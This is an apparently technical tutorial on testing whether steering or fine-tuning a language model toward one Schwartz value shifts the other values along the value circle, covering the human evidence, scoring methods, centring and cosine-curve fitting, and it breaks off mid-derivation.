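# Testing whether edits to a language model's values spread as the circle of human values predicts

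## The circle of values and what it predicts about an edit

The theory of basic human values describes what people treat as important in life and how those priorities relate to one another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published its best-known version in 1992. It names ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, and places them on a circle. Values with compatible motives are next to each other, and values with conflicting motives are opposite. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports support for the theory in over 200 samples from more than 70 countries.

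Researchers can score a language model's answers on the same ten values and change the model so that it favours one of them. If the circle describes how values behave in general, it should predict how the scores on the other nine change. Whether it does can be tested statistically, but the result depends on exactly what the circle implies.

### Ten values in a fixed order

| Value | What it aims at | Higher-order group | Angle |
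|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | 0° |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | 36° |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change or self-enhancement | 72° |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement | 108° |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | 144° |
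| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation | 180° |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation | 216° |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation | 252° |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence | 288° |
| Universalism | Tolerance and welfare of everyone, care for nature | Self-transcendence | 324° |

The list is circular, so universalism is next to self-direction. Its starting point and direction are arbitrary. Of the four groups, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Hedonism is on the border between two groups, and researchers assign it to either one.

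Values conflict when it is hard to pursue them at the same time. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz’s*, give the example of someone who seeks security by avoiding risks and so gives up the new experiences that self-direction and stimulation require. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, point out that freedom and obedience conflict because they often lead to opposite behaviour, not because the words contradict each other. This distinction matters for language models because they learn from words. If strengthening one value in a model weakens its opposite, a contradiction between the words' definitions is not enough to explain the effect.

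Schwartz and colleagues later refined the ten values into 19, mostly by splitting broad ones (security, for instance, into personal and societal parts). They also added two values, face and humility, at borders between regions. Research on detecting values in text has also used a list of 20, which adds objectivity under universalism.

### Steps and angles

The step distance between two values is the number of steps from one to the other along the shorter arc of the circle. If the ten values are numbered from 0 to 9 in the order of the table, the step distance between values i and j is the smaller of |i − j| and 10 − |i − j|. For example, self-direction (0) and universalism (9) are one step apart, because 10 − 9 = 1. The angular distance is the step distance times 36 degrees, so self-direction and security, which are five steps apart, are 180 degrees apart.

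The same method works for longer lists. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026), who trained a classifier to detect values in sentences, spaced the 19 refined values equally around the circle, about 19 degrees apart. Because 19 is odd, no value has an exact opposite, and the largest possible distance is nine steps, or about 171 degrees.

Spacing the values equally is a convenience. Bardi and colleagues describe the structure as a quasi-circumplex, meaning a circle without specific gradients, so the theory fixes the order of the values but not the size of the gaps between them. In Schwartz's original drawing, tradition and conformity share one wedge, at different distances from the centre. Taken literally, this gives nine directions, 40 degrees apart, instead of ten. Tradition and conformity are then 0 degrees apart instead of 36, and hedonism and tradition are 160 degrees apart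 instead of 180.

There is some evidence that the true gaps are uneven. In *Taking Advantage of the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Huismans and van Schuur (2010) surveyed 267 first-year students and were able to place 246 of them on a circle of evenly spaced values. They then compared the students' positions with how religious the students considered themselves. A sine curve that peaked near tradition and was lowest near hedonism explained 18% of the variance. They noted that the curve would have fitted better with wider gaps from benevolence through tradition, conformity and security, but they kept the even spacing because they had no sound basis for choosing another. A conclusion about a model should therefore carry little weight if it holds when the values are 36 degrees apart but fails when the spacing changes modestly.

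### What the circle predicts

An edit is any change meant to strengthen or weaken one value in a model, called the target value. An edit can be an instruction in the prompt, an activation vector (a set of numbers added to the model's internal state while it produces text) or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). A value shift is a value's score after the edit minus its score before. Spillover is the change the edit causes in values other than the target. The ten value shifts from one edit make up its shift profile.

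For an edit that strengthens its target, the circle predicts:

1. The target's neighbours rise too.
2. The values opposite the target fall.
3. Between these extremes the shifts change smoothly with distance, and the peak is at the target.

Suppose an edit raises benevolence by 0.6 points on a six-point scale. In an idealised profile, its neighbours on the circle, tradition and universalism, would rise by about 0.5, and conformity and self-direction by about 0.2. Security and stimulation would fall by 0.2, power and hedonism by 0.5, and achievement, which is opposite benevolence, by 0.6. An edit that weakens its target value should produce the same pattern with the signs reversed.

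These predictions can fail separately. If an edit makes a model more enthusiastic about everything, neighbouring values will rise but opposing values will not fall. If an edit raises every value on one side of the circle by the same amount and lowers every value on the other side, the predictions about neighbours and opposites will hold, but the changes will not vary gradually around the circle or peak at any one value.

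The circle predicts that an edit promoting one value will make the opposite values fall relative to the rest, though their raw scores might even rise. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, correlated people's raw ratings of the ten values in five samples, and between 76% and 100% of the correlations were positive. People who rate one value highly tend to rate most values highly, often including the opposite one. The clear oppositions depend on centring, which here means subtracting each person's own mean rating to leave only relative importance. Borg and colleagues make the same point about individuals. A person can give high ratings to opposite values, and the theory only holds that such values are incompatible relative to that person's mean.

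Centring also makes some values fall by arithmetic alone. If an edit raises the target by 1.0 and changes nothing else, the centred shifts are +0.9 for the target and −0.1 for each of the other nine values. A small uniform drop is therefore no evidence for the circle. To support the circle, the opposite value has to drop further than the values in between.

### From differences between people to change in one model

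The main evidence for the circle is correlations across people. A negative correlation between power and universalism means that people who care relatively more about power tend to care relatively less about universalism. Such studies compare different people rather than observing what happens when one person changes, and a pattern across people may not hold within any one of them. For example, fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. An edit changes one system, so these correlations do not establish what it will do.

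Unfolding analysis can test whether the circle describes individual people's priorities. It places people and values in the same space, so that each person's point lies closest to the values that person rates highest. Borg and Bardi report that earlier analyses of their five samples, with centred ratings, all gave two-dimensional maps with the values on a circle and the people scattered inside it. The samples ranged from 69 British students to 2,261 British residents and included 75 students in Iran. In *Basic human values*, Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) looked for the same structure in memory through three experiments in which people rated values in pairs. Maio and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the circle predicts how fast people rate values. These findings make it more plausible that the circle reflects something about how one mind weighs its priorities, but it still describes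 priorities when they are not changing.

Bardi and colleagues argue that value change should follow the circle because conflicting values are hard to live with. They imagine an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. If conformity and self-direction have both recently become more important to the employee, every such request will bring the two values into conflict. After enough of these requests, the employee is likely to let one of the values decline, though this may take time.

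This mechanism seems unlikely to carry over to a language model, because adding an activation vector changes the model's scores at once, without months of uncomfortable decisions. If the spillover still follows the circle, the more likely source is the training text, which was written by people whose values are related in this way. That explanation is a conjecture, and it gives a weaker reason to expect the full pattern in a model than the theory gives for humans.

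### What happens when people's values change

In four studies, Bardi and colleagues measured the same people's values twice to test whether changes in the ten values also formed a circle. For each person, they subtracted the first score for each value from the second. They then used the correlations among these differences to plot the values in two dimensions, and compared their order with Schwartz's.

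| Participants | Time between measurements | Values out of place |
|---|---|---|
| 811 high school students, mostly in Germany | 9 months | Achievement and power swapped; universalism and benevolence swapped |
| 129 British university students | 1 year | Universalism and benevolence swapped; achievement near the centre |
| 119 British university students | 3 months | Universalism and benevolence swapped; stimulation far from hedonism |
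| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | Hedonism swapped with achievement and power; the social part of universalism near security |

These are good matches by the standards of this literature. Only one of the 40 samples that Schwartz examined in 1992 had the values in perfect order, even though those were static ratings, which are less noisy than differences between two ratings. Bardi and colleagues also compared a map forced into the four higher-order regions with an unconstrained one. The forced map fitted nearly as well in three studies but clearly worse in the three-month study. The plots are a coarse summary because two dimensions captured only 33% to 36% of the variance in the changes.

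Some of the deviations contradict the prediction that neighbours rise together. In the three-month study, changes in stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours, correlated at −0.26. Across the studies, changes in universalism tended to correlate negatively with changes in its neighbour, self-direction. If strengthening universalism in a model lowers self-direction, that result contradicts the textbook circle but matches the human data on change.

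Bardi and colleagues summarise the pattern as slight increases in compatible values and decreases in conflicting ones. Some of that asymmetry may come from centring. Three of the four studies used centred scores, and for ten centred scores of similar variance, the average correlation between them must be about −0.11 even without any underlying structure. Bardi and colleagues correctly reply that this constraint does not determine which values change to offset a change in another. They also point out that their maps used changes in rank order, which centring does not affect. But ranks also have a fixed total, so a similar constraint applies.

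The larger limitation is that no one in these studies tried to change a particular value. The values changed because of life events, and one event can change several values directly. The results therefore show which changes occur together across people, but not whether changing one value changes the others.

The first experiment by Maio and colleagues is much closer to an edit. It randomly assigned 175 Cardiff University students, nine of whom the analysis later excluded as suspicious, to a control task or to one of four kinds of feedback. The feedback was an invented ranking of 16 values by fellow students, with the four values from one higher-order group in the top four places. The opposing group ranked about as low on average as the two unrelated groups, so the feedback did not single it out for demotion. Participants read a flattering explanation of the top four values and wrote their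 own. They had ranked those 16 values beforehand, and afterwards they ranked 16 different values, again four per group. Any effect therefore had to spread to values that the feedback had not mentioned. The average changes, in rank places with positive numbers for greater importance, were:

| Feedback favoured | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
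| Openness | +2.40 | −0.49 | −1.76 | −0.30 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.12 | +2.33 | −0.31 | −2.49 |
| Conservation | −2.17 | −0.59 | +2.74 | +0.21 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.13 | −2.60 | +0.38 | +2.34 |
| Nothing (control) | +0.18 | −0.25 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

When one group of values climbs in a ranking, others must drop. The opposite group dropped by 1.8 to 2.6 places, whereas if a climb of 2.4 places had been offset evenly, each of the other three groups would have dropped by about 0.8. None of the unrelated groups differed significantly from the control condition. This is the best human evidence that raising some values lowers the opposing ones. The effect appeared within a single session, without the months of adjustment that the conflict argument would lead one to expect.

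The experiment provides less evidence about whether an edit's effects vary smoothly around the circle. With four groups at 90-degree intervals, a smooth curve would produce a rise in one group, a fall in the opposite group and no change in the other two. Two independent oppositions, in which raising one group lowers only its opposite, would produce the same results. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scoring the ten finer values separately, which the experiment did not do.

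Maio and colleagues then tried priming, a weaker intervention than changing values, in which they brought a value to mind without arguing for it and watched how people behaved. In one experiment, 58 students unscrambled sentences that contained security words, self-direction words or, for the control group, the names of clothes, and then worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons. On a four-point scale of how soon they reached for a clean pen or a wipe, the security group averaged 3.21, the control group 2.84 and the self-direction group 2.30. In another experiment, with 60 students, people asked to learn more about 46% of the quiz answers they didn't know after seeing self-direction words, compared with 36% in the control group and 24% after security words.

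Both times, the groups fell in the predicted order and the two primed groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the control group on a two-sided test (p-values from 0.08 to 0.24). That weakens the evidence considerably, because two opposite primes can produce a gap even when only one of them has any effect. An experiment with 116 students gave clearer results. When students rated themselves on negative traits, tradition words made them more modest than the control group and stimulation words made them less modest. On positive traits there was no significant difference. In a last experiment, on the other opposition, achievement words improved success at puzzles and reduced helpfulness, and benevolence words did the reverse.

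Not every study of values over time finds the trade-off. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked people how important various values had been to them, were now and would be in the future. In the first of their four studies, each of the 124 undergraduates saw only two opposing groups of values, which should have made the conflict easy to notice. Students who rated self-transcendence and self-enhancement said both had grown in importance and would keep growing. Ratings of openness also rose, while those of conservation showed no steady trend. Only older participants, in the fourth study, showed some sign of recognising the conflict.

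These were raw ratings, which easily rise together, and they record people's beliefs about how they changed rather than observed change. So they do not overturn the feedback experiment. But a language model that fills in a values questionnaire after an edit is also describing itself, and it could report that opposing values rose together even if its choices favor one at the expense of the other.

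## Turning a model's answers into value shifts

Testing the circle requires measuring how much each edit shifts each of the ten values, but a model gives only answers. Converting those answers into shifts can hide a real pattern or produce a false one.

### From single answers to a shift profile

The model answers the same items before and after the edit, and a value's shift is the average change over all the items that measure it. Suppose three items measure power on a scale from 1 to 6, and an edit toward power has these invented effects:

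| Power item | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 2.0 | 3.3 | +1.3 |
| Authority over others | 2.7 | 3.6 | +0.9 |
| Being the leader | 1.7 | 3.1 | +1.4 |
| Average | 2.13 | 3.33 | +1.20 |

Subtracting one average from the other also gives 1.20, but the paired differences show how precise that figure is. The items start at quite different levels, but the edit moves them by similar amounts, so the standard error (the typical error of an average) is only 0.15. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give 0.33.

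Pairing only helps if everything else stays the same, including the wording, the order of the answer options and the language. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared models' answers to about 8,000 questions across paraphrases, translations and formats. The larger models of that time were at least as consistent as human participants, but less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. To reduce the remaining noise, researchers can ask each item in several wordings and average the answers. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) did this with three prompt templates for a values questionnaire.

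Repeating the calculation for all ten values gives the shift profile. The running example is the following invented profile for an edit toward power.

| Value | Steps from power | Value shift |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0 | +1.2 |
| Achievement | 1 | +0.5 |
| Security | 1 | +0.2 |
| Hedonism | 2 | +0.3 |
| Conformity | 2 | −0.1 |
| Stimulation | 3 | +0.1 |
| Tradition | 3 | −0.2 |
| Self-direction | 4 | −0.1 |
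| Benevolence | 4 | −0.5 |
| Universalism | 5 | −0.4 |

The average shift is +0.35 for values one step from power, +0.10 at two steps, −0.05 at three, −0.30 at four, and −0.40 for universalism, which is opposite power. This is broadly what the circle predicts, but the individual values fit less well. Hedonism rises more than security, although security is closer to power, and benevolence falls more than universalism, although universalism is further away.

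### Questionnaires, forced choices and free text

The item scores can come from a questionnaire, from choices between two answers, or from free text that a second model scores.

In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves on a six-point scale. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes it as one of the most established instruments for detecting shifts in people's value priorities. Running it on a model takes little compute, and it uses the same scale for all ten values, which makes their shifts easy to compare.

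However, every portrait describes someone who holds the value in question, so an edit that makes a model more inclined to agree will raise all ten scores. Models don't necessarily share the human tendency to say yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with more than 37,975 variations of questions and found that they leaned toward "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". An edit might strengthen or weaken either tendency without affecting any value.

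Forced choices keep a model's tendency to say yes from affecting its scores, although a preference for the first option can still affect them. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) added activation vectors for 20 values to several models and had the models choose between an answer that expressed a value and a neutral one. A value's score was the share of pairs in which the model chose the answer that expressed it, and its shift was the change in that share. These scores can be coarse. With 200 pairs per value and 20 of them held out for testing, one changed answer moves a value's score by five percentage points.

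Percentages also make shifts hard to compare when values start at different levels, because a model that already chooses an answer 90% of the time has little room to move. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing an answer to the chance of not choosing it, correct for this. A rise from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.41 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 94% is a shift of 0.55.

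The alternative answer matters even more, because it can build the opposition that the circle predicts into the test. If each pair sets power against universalism, every extra choice of power is a lost choice for universalism. The problem shrinks if each of the ten values is paired with each of the other nine equally often. An edit that raises only power will then lower every other value's score by the same small amount, which doesn't resemble the circular pattern. Neutral alternatives, as in *Steering Geometry*, avoid the forced trade-off altogether.

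Free text comes closest to how people use a model. The model answers an open question, and a judge model scores how strongly the answer expresses each value. Han and colleagues tested the same activation vectors on the questionnaire and on free text, using one seven-billion-parameter model in English. One set of vectors came from the model's ordinary responses, and the other came from its responses to an instruction to prioritise a value. The target values rose by an average of 1.86 points with the first set and 2.44 with the second on the six-point questionnaire, but by only 1.03 and 1.12 on the 0–10 scale for free text.

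The shift is 37% to 49% of the available range on the questionnaire but 10% to 11% in free text. Part of the gap may arise because Han and colleagues also used the questionnaire to choose the strength and location of the vectors. Even so, a large shift in how the model describes itself can accompany a small shift in what it writes. Spillover is usually smaller than the effect on the target, so it may be hard to detect in free text.

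Judges also add noise. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) present *VALUEFLOW*, a framework for measuring and controlling how strongly a model expresses values. They asked several language models to rate the same texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it), and the sign of the rating flipped between judges 48% of the time. Results were steadier when they asked a judge to rank texts instead. In their tests of edits, the judge ranks each response among five reference texts with known scores, and repeats this three times with different references.

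A formula known as the Plackett–Luce model then converts the rankings into a score. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which the next text to be picked is text *i* with probability

e^θᵢ / Σ e^θⱼ,

where θ is a text's score and the sum covers all texts not yet picked. With the reference scores fixed, the response's score is the θ that makes the observed rankings most likely. In the comparison of the two methods, ranking reduced the sign flips to 29% and the average change under a reworded prompt from 3.6 points to 2.3.

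Kim and colleagues estimate the scores separately for each value, so in a shift profile, a two-point rise in power and a two-point fall in universalism may not be equally large. Dividing each value's shift by the spread of that value's scores among unedited responses gives the ten shifts a common unit, but it exaggerates the shifts of values that hardly vary among those responses. Ranking also doesn't help if the judge confuses two neighbouring values, and that confusion would look like spillover.

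The three readouts have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a larger sample from one. If universalism falls in both questionnaire answers and free text after an edit toward power, a change in the model's tendency to agree is an unlikely explanation.

### What centring removes and what it creates

Stacking the profiles of several edits gives a shift matrix, with one row per edit and one column per value. Its raw numbers mix spillover with two other effects. An edit may raise or lower every score, and some values may move easily whichever value the edit targets.

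Row centring removes the first effect by subtracting an edit's average shift from each of its value shifts. GESIS, a German social-science institute, recommends the same step for people's answers to a short version of the PVQ. Centring the scores from before and after an edit separately, then taking the difference, gives the same result as centring the shifts.

Suppose the edit toward power had also made the model more agreeable, adding 0.4 to every shift. Universalism would then show a shift of 0.0 instead of −0.4, hiding its fall. Row centring gives the same profile with or without the extra 0.4. It also preserves the gaps between values, so it can't change how well a single profile correlates with the circle. But it hides whether the opposite value fell or only rose less than the others, so the raw average should appear alongside the centred shifts.

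The method assumes that a general rise affects all values equally, but this assumption fails near the top of the scale. Suppose an edit's only effect is to push every score up by 0.8, and the model already scores 5.6 out of 6 on benevolence and 5.5 on universalism. Those two values can rise by only 0.4 and 0.5. After row centring, they appear to fall by 0.33 and 0.23, while the other eight values appear to rise by 0.07. This pattern looks like a weak edit toward power or achievement. Such limits occur in practice. Kim and colleagues found that security, which models already endorsed strongly, shifted mostly downward.

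Column centring subtracts each value's average shift across all edits, leaving only the part of the shift that is specific to each edit. If universalism falls by about 0.3 whichever value an edit targets, its fall after an edit toward power is weak evidence that the two values are opposed.

The result of column centring depends on which edits are in the matrix. Suppose an edit toward power lowers universalism by 0.4 and an edit toward achievement lowers it by 0.3. The column average is −0.35, so the centred shifts are −0.05 and +0.05. The edit toward achievement now appears to raise universalism, although it lowered it. With only two edits, the centred shifts for each value are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Centring is much safer when the targets are spread evenly around the circle, because their predicted effects on each value then largely cancel out in the average.

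Column centring also does not correct for values that barely respond. In Kim and colleagues' tests with single targets, conformity hardly moved in either direction. Its average shift was close to zero, so centring would subtract almost nothing, and its small shifts would still make the circle look flatter at that point.

Two-way centring corrects for both effects:

centred shift = shift − row average − column average + overall average.

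In the running example, universalism shifts by −0.4, and the row average, leaving out power, is −0.02. If the column average were −0.15 and the overall average −0.05, the centred shift would be −0.4 + 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.05 = −0.28. Abootorabi and colleagues used two-way centring on a matrix of 20 edits and 20 values because some of their vectors were strong in general and some values were easy to improve.

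The averages should leave out each edit's effect on its own target. That effect is usually the largest number in its row and column, so subtracting an average that includes it would carry part of it into the other values' numbers. But leaving it out means each row lacks a different column, so with ten values, one round of subtraction leaves a ninth of the row and column effects in place. Repeating the subtraction until every row and column averages zero removes the rest.

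Two-way centring is less essential when every value serves as a target once. With the target left out, the cosines that the circle predicts add up to −1 in every row and column. Additive row and column effects therefore can't create a linear correlation with those cosines, although they add scatter that makes a real correlation look weaker. This no longer holds when the edits cover only part of the circle. If all the edits aim at power or achievement, and benevolence and universalism fall easily under any edit, the column effects alone will look like opposition.

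Centring can also make a partial pattern look complete. Suppose each edit raises the edited value's two neighbours by 0.3 and leaves every other value unchanged. Two-way centring turns their raw shifts of zero into −0.07, so the opposite value seems to fall when it didn't change.

### Combining edits in opposite directions

Strong edits can damage a model in ways unrelated to values. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) tested steering strengths from 0 to 5 and reports that scores on a rating scale in Chinese dropped sharply above 1. Han and colleagues found that stronger vectors raised scores on the questionnaire but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They accepted some damage, using the highest strength that lowered MMLU scores by less than five points.

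Row centring can't remove damage that affects values unequally. For example, damage might pull a model's scores toward the middle of the scale. If every score moves a fifth of the way toward 3.5, benevolence falls from 5.5 to 5.1 and power rises from 2.0 to 2.3. If a model initially scores higher on benevolence than on power, damage alone can therefore resemble an edit toward power.

An edit in the opposite direction can separate the two effects. With activation vectors, this only requires changing the sign, and Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, applied vectors for moral concerns such as care and loyalty with both signs. Let *s* be the effect on a value and *g* the general damage to its score. If both edits cause the same damage, the shifts are

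toward the target: *g* + *s*

away from the target: *g* − *s*

Half the difference between them is *s*, and half their sum is *g*. The drift toward the middle described above, added to the effects from the running example, gives these numbers:

| Value | Edit toward power | Edit away from power | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +1.5 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Benevolence | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

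The method also reduces noise. Both shifts use the same scores from before the edit, so those scores cancel out when one shift is subtracted from the other. If the edited and unedited runs are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the standard error is half that of a single before-and-after comparison.

All this assumes that raising and lowering a value mirror each other, which is often untrue. Kim and colleagues instructed ten models to favour or reject 32 values from several theories, including Schwartz's. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. In one comparison, responses still scored +4.7 for conformity on the scale from −10 to +10 when models were told to reject it, compared with +7.1 when told to favour it. The difference was much larger for benevolence, which went from −3.3 to +6.5.

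Kim and colleagues also gave models five targets at once, with strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2. The value with the +2 target dominated the responses. The negative targets mostly weakened the expression of a value rather than making the model oppose it. Five competing instructions are more complicated than an edit with one target, so this result may not apply directly to such an edit. But the results for hedonism and conformity show that single targets can have lopsided effects too.

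If an edit away from power only causes damage, half the difference between the two edits' profiles has the same shape as the true effect of the edit toward power but is half the size. If the two edits cause different amounts of damage, half of the difference in damage remains in the result. Researchers should therefore report each edit's profile as well as the combined one. The circle predicts that an edit away from power will raise universalism, but the combined profile can't show whether it did, because an effect in one direction alone could produce the same numbers.

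### Why the target must be left out

An edit toward power should raise power whether or not values form a circle, so including that rise in the test would wrongly count it as evidence for the circle.

To see how much credit, take an edit that raises its target by 1 and leaves the other nine values unchanged. There is no spillover at all. The circle predicts a cosine curve that peaks at the target, with these values in order around the circle:

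1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81, −1, −0.81, −0.31, 0.31, 0.81

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. It is calculated in three steps:

1. Multiply each shift's deviation from its mean by the matching cosine's deviation from its mean, and add up the products. The cosines average zero and only the target has a shift, so the sum is 1 × 1 = 1.
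2. Add up the squared deviations in each list. The shifts average 0.1, so their sum is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. The squared cosines add up to 5.
3. Divide the first result by the square root of the product of the other two: *r* = 1/√(0.9 × 5) = 0.47.

The cosine explains 22% of the variance (*R*² = 1/4.5 = 0.22), so an edit without any spillover seems to fit the circle moderately well. The size of the rise doesn't matter, because multiplying every shift by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. For *n* evenly spaced values, *R*² is 2/(*n* − 1), so 20 values would still give *r* = 0.32 and *R*² = 0.11.

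More edits make the mistake worse. If ten such edits each target a different value, the correlation between all 100 entries of the shift matrix and the predicted cosines is still 0.47. That correlation would not be statistically significant with ten data points, but with 100 a standard test would give a p-value of about one in a million, even though no edit affected any value except its target.

Without the target, the nine remaining shifts are all zero, and the correlation is undefined because they don't vary. With random noise in the scores, the correlation would vary around zero, as it should. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore scored transfer between values only on the 380 entries of their matrix where the target and the measured value differ. The target's own shift is still a useful check that the edit worked, and belongs in a separate column.

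The target value can also affect the other values' scores through shared items. Many of the arguments that Abootorabi and colleagues used were labelled with more than one value. If an argument expresses both power and achievement, an edit toward power may make the model choose it more often, and achievement will seem to rise even if the model cares no more about success than before. Neighbouring values are especially likely to share items, so the overlap produces the pattern that the circle predicts. The scores for the other nine values should therefore exclude any item that also carries the target's label.

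## Fitting a cosine curve to the shifts from one edit

An edit's shift profile contains nine numbers when the target is left out. Fitting the predicted cosine curve to them shows how strong the pattern is, where it peaks and how much of the variation it leaves unexplained.

### The model and its origins

For a value at a given angle on the circle, the model is

shift = elevation + amplitude × cos(angle − phase) + error

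Elevation is the curve's average level around the circle, amplitude is the height of its peak above that level, and phase is the angle of the peak. If an edit toward power matched the circle, the curve's phase would be 144 degrees, the angle of power, and its amplitude would be clearly above zero. A rise or fall common to all the values changes only the elevation, so row centring doesn't affect the amplitude, the phase or the fit.

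Interpersonal psychologists have long used this curve in the structural summary method. They measure people on eight scales arranged in a circle and reduce each profile to its elevation, amplitude, phase (which they call displacement) and fit. Schwartz made a similar prediction for values, which Zacharopoulos, Hanel and colleagues spell out in *Nonlinear Associations between Human Values and Neuroanatomy*. If something outside the circle, such as a personality trait, correlates positively with one value, it should correlate less strongly with that value's neighbours and negatively with its opposite. The ten correlations should form a sine wave when plotted in order, and a sine wave has the same shape as a cosine.

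In brain scans of 85 students, they report such a wave for two measures of white matter and for grey matter in several frontal regions. They tested for the wave's shape without predicting which human value it would peak at. An edit allows a stricter test because its target fixes the peak in advance.

### Turning the curve into a regression

Ordinary regression can't estimate the phase directly, because it sits inside the cosine. A standard identity solves this by splitting the curve into two parts:

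amplitude × cos(angle − phase) = *a* × cos(angle) + *b* × sin(angle)

Regression can estimate *a* and *b*. The amplitude is then √(*a*² + *b*²), and the phase is the angle whose tangent is *b*/*a*, in the quadrant that matches the signs of *a* and *b*.

The calculation is easiest with angles measured from the target. In the running example, this puts power at 0 degrees, security at 36 and achievement at −36. A fixed-phase fit uses only the cosine, so the peak must be at power, or directly opposite if *a* is negative. A free-phase fit also uses the sine, which lets the peak fall anywhere on the circle.

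The fixed-phase fit takes three steps:

1. Add up the squared deviations of the nine cosines from their mean. All ten cosines sum to 0 and their squares to 5. Without power's own cosine, which is 1, the sums are −1 and 4, so the squared deviations add up to 4 − 1/9 = 3.89.
2. Multiply each shift's deviation from its mean by the matching cosine's deviation, and add up the products. The result is 1.52.
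3. Divide the second number by the first. The slope *a* is 1.52/3.89 = 0.39.

The squared deviations of the shifts add up to 0.856, so *r* = 1.52/√(3.89 × 0.856) = 0.83 and *R*² = 0.70.

The free-phase fit adds a sine term with coefficient *b*. The sines sum to 0 and their squares sum to 5. Leaving out power changes neither sum, because its sine is 0. The products of the shifts and sines sum to −1.08, so *b* = −1.08/5 = −0.22. The sine and cosine are uncorrelated here, so adding the sine term leaves *a* unchanged. The amplitude is √(0.39² + 0.22²) = 0.45, and the curve peaks 29 degrees from power, toward achievement. *R*² rises to 0.97.

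| Value | Actual shift | Fixed-phase curve | Free-phase curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +0.5 | +0.34 | +0.46 |
| Security | +0.2 | +0.34 | +0.21 |
| Hedonism | +0.3 | +0.14 | +0.35 |
| Conformity | −0.1 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Stimulation | +0.1 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| Tradition | −0.2 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Self-direction | −0.1 | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| Benevolence | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| Universalism | −0.4 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

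The fixed-phase curve is symmetric around power, so it predicts the same shift for both values at each distance from power. The actual shifts are higher on the achievement side at every distance, and the free-phase curve accounts for this by moving its peak toward achievement.

Textbook formulas for the structural summary method replace the regression with sums of products multiplied by 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of scales. This shortcut is valid only if the scales are evenly spaced around the full circle. Without the power scale, it puts the peak 35 degrees away instead of 29.

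### A good fit with the peak in the wrong place

The free-phase curve explains nearly all the variation in the shifts, which rise and fall smoothly around the circle, as the theory predicts. But the curve peaks only 7 degrees from achievement, so the shifts look more like the effects of an edit toward achievement.

With these evenly spaced values, the fixed-phase slope equals the amplitude times the cosine of the angle between the peak and the target, which here is 0.45 × cos(29°) = 0.39. If the same curve peaked 90 degrees from power, the slope would be zero. If it peaked at universalism, the slope would be −0.45, the reverse of the prediction. In either case, the free-phase fit could still explain 97% of the variation. A high free-phase *R*² therefore supports only the claim that the shifts follow some cosine around the circle. The prediction also requires the curve to peak at or near the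 target.

A reasonable rule, if researchers set it before seeing the data, is that the peak must lie within half a step (18 degrees) of the target, so that the target is the value nearest the peak. The running example fails this rule.

A misplaced peak could have several causes. The examples used to train an edit toward power might be mostly about ambition and winning, which are closer to achievement. Power and achievement could also share test items, or the true gaps between values could differ from 36 degrees. Under the spacing in Schwartz's original drawing, the fixed-phase *R*² in the example falls from 0.70 to 0.48, while the free-phase *R*² falls only from 0.97 to 0.95 and the peak moves to 37 degrees away from power.

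The fitted curve also predicts the shift in the target, which was left out of the fit. Both curves predict a rise of 0.41 for power, but power rose by 1.2. About two-thirds of the rise is therefore specific to power.

### How well pure noise fits a cosine

A flexible curve fits even random numbers to some extent. If an edit affects only its target, and the other nine shifts are independent normal errors of equal variance, the chance of a given *R*² has an exact formula.

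Nine numbers can vary in eight independent directions once their mean is removed. The cosine and sine span two of these, and the residuals lie in the other six. Let *A* be the sum of squares in the two fitted directions and *B* the sum of squares in the other six, both in units of the error variance. Then *R*² = *A*/(*A* + *B*), so *R*² exceeds *x* when *A* exceeds *B* × *x*/(1 − *x*).

*A* is the sum of two squared standard normal variables, and such a sum exceeds any number *t* with probability e^(−*t*/2). The next step is to average this probability over the possible values of *B*. For a sum of *k* squared standard normal variables, the average of e^(−*sB*) is (1 + 2*s*)^(−*k*/2). Here *k* = 6 and 2*s* = *x*/(1 − *x*), which gives

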